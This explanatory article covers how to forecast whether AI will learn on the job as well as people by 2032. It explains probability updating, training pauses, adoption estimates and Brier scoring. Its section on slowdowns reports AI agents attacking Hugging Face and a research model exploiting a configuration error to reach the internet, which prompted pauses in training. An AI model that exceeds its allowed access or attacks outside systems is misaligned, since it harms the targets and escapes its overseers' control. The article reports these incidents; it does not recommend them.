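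For example, a company might report that its AI's error rate on one employer's work fell month by month without engineers' help. Suppose the chance of seeing such a report by the end of 2028 is 60% if the event is near and 30% if it isn't. Seeing the report would raise the forecast to 72%, and not seeing one by then would lower the forecast to 42%. Forecasters who would raise their forecast if the report appeared have to lower it if none does.

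Evidence for a scenario changes the event's probability less than equally strong evidence for the event itself. An observation that is twice as likely if present methods suffice as in either of the other scenarios raises that scenario's weight from 35% to 52%, but raises the total probability only to 63%. The effect is smaller because the event could still come late if present methods suffice, or early in the second scenario.

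| Observation | What it would show | What it wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on one employer's work falls month by month without engineers' help | The AI is learning that job, if the cases haven't become easier and nobody has replaced the model | That it learns as fast as a new hire, or could learn other jobs |
| An AI clerk masters new billing rules after ten corrected cases, as a person does | It needs about as little experience as a person for that lesson | That its lessons add up over six months |
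| A small model learns thousands of facts in sequence and forgets almost nothing | Researchers can prevent one kind of forgetting | That a full-size model can learn skills from messy feedback |
| AI proves another famous conjecture | AI is very good at problems a computer can check | That it can learn from scarce, slow feedback |
| An insurer lets AI settle claims unsupervised | The insurer trusts it enough to adopt it | That it learned the job there, since it may have trained on years of claims beforehand |

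The first two observations might reasonably double the odds. Another proof might be only 1.1 times as likely if the event is near as if it is not, which would raise the probability from 56% to 58%.

### Deliberate slowdowns

OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security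 concerns*.

Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

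In early December, OpenAI is training its most advanced models again, while Anthropic doesn't plan to start pretraining its next one before January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by then, but that smaller research projects continue. Outsiders can't check how much time the company has lost. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company kept releasing products. But the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also told investors about a delay, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

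These pauses are too short to make much difference to a forecast for 2032. The total in the example rises by about 7 points a year around then, so even a six-week delay to the whole field would lower it by less than 1 point. One company's delay matters even less if a rival would have got there first. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

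Permanent safety measures could matter more than short pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic also want common rules. OpenAI has proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law requiring every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.

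A forecaster should therefore give two probabilities, one assuming the fastest feasible progress and one allowing for slowdowns. Suppose the 56% assumes that developers go as fast as they can. A one-year delay to the whole field would lower it to about 49%, the original figure for the end of 2031, and a three-year delay would lower it to about 32%. If there is a 50% chance of no significant delay, a 40% chance of a one-year delay and a 10% chance of a three-year delay, the probability allowing for slowdowns is about 51%.

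The effect of a pause is harder to estimate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes a conditional forecast, which is what to expect if an event happens, from a causal one, which is the difference the event makes. The distinction matters here because companies are more likely to pause when their models are advancing quickly.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and companies pause in 80% of fast cases and 20% of slow ones. If progress is fast, the chance that AI learns as well as people do in real work by 2032 is 80% without a pause and 70% with one. If progress is slow, the chance is 30% without a pause and 20% with one. A pause therefore lowers the chance by 10 points in both cases. But because pauses are more common when progress is fast, AI reaches this level by 2032 in 60% of cases with a pause and 40% of cases without one, and comparing only those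 two figures would lead to the wrong conclusion that pauses speed up AI.

An AI forecaster could work through many more combinations than this, but its answers need checking because the scenario calculation consists almost entirely of conditional questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

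### From feasibility to adoption

A forecast of adoption has to combine the chance that AI becomes able to do the work in each period with the chance that organisations adopt it in the time left. Suppose adoption means that AI fills a tenth of vacancies in the five occupations of the 50-workplace trial. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the chance of this is 15% within two years of AI becoming able to do the work and 50% within four.

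By the first weights, there is a 23% chance that AI passes the test by the end of 2028, which leaves at least four years for adoption by the end of 2032. There is a further 19% chance that it passes in 2029 or 2030, which leaves at least two. Counting only those minimum times gives

0.23 × 0.50 + 0.19 × 0.15 ≈ 14%

The chance of adoption by the end of 2032 is therefore much lower than the 56% chance of feasibility. The 14% estimate is slightly too low because it doesn't count systems that pass in 2031 or 2032, or the extra time available to some earlier ones. It also leaves out cheap systems that fill vacancies without ever learning on the job. An independent 10% chance of that would raise the total to about 23%.

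### Scoring the forecast before 2033

Once the outcome is known, forecasters can score the main forecast with the Brier score, where lower is better. A 56% forecast that the event happens by the end of 2032 scores 0.19 if it does and 0.31 if it doesn't. A 41% forecast scores 0.35 and 0.17 respectively, but one result isn't enough to tell which forecaster reasoned better.

The Brier score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and rewards people for giving their real opinion. Someone who believes the chance is 56% can expect a score of about 0.25 by saying so, but 0.36 by exaggerating to 90%. The score also penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, that forecast scores 0.90.

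Waiting until 2033 for feedback would be a waste, so forecasters should also answer interim questions, such as these:

- By the end of 2027, will an independent group publish monthly error rates for an AI and a new hire doing the same job?
- By the end of 2028, will an AI with three months' experience in a real office beat a fresh copy of itself by at least 10 percentage points on new cases?
- By the end of 2029, will an AI meet the 50-workplace trial's standard in one occupation?

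The best interim questions have different likely answers in different scenarios. Suppose the chance of "yes" to the second question is 80% if present methods suffice, 40% if AI needs a new method and 10% if there are deeper obstacles. The first set of weights then gives a 48% chance of "yes", and the second gives 34%. Forecasters would need about 200 independent questions like this to tell which set was better. This estimate uses the same standard as the earlier one of 340 questions for forecasts of 30% and 20%.

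A single answer can still change the weights considerably. A "yes" would raise the weight on present methods from 35% to 58% for one forecaster and from 15% to 35% for the other. Todd's experience suggests such corrections help. He had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If no system would pass by the end of 2028, the chance of a pass by 2032 falls from 56% to 43%, because the earlier years have been ruled out. A forecaster who then lowers it again because nobody has reported falling error rates is mostly counting the same lack of progress a second time.

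Surveys and trends aren't independent, because many survey respondents have seen the trends. If a new trend line leads a forecaster to double the odds that AI will learn this well by a given date, the forecast rises from 56% to 72%. If survey respondents then predict earlier dates and the forecaster doubles the odds again, it reaches 84%. But if the respondents were only reacting to the trend line, the forecast should stay at 72%.

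Forecasters' ranges are often too narrow, even when they know the subject well. Todd counts three of his five panel forecasts as inside his ranges, although two of those are for the end of 2026 and could still change. The other two results were far outside his ranges. Forecasters can often widen a range sensibly by asking what would have to be true for the event to happen much earlier or later, and giving that scenario some weight.

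The last error is to change the definition midway. Suppose a forecaster gives a 56% chance that an AI will pass the six-month test by 2032. In 2029, an AI becomes as good as a human video editor, and the forecaster declares the test passed. The results for the other occupations haven't been settled, so the original forecast should stay open, though the video-editing result is new evidence that an AI will pass.
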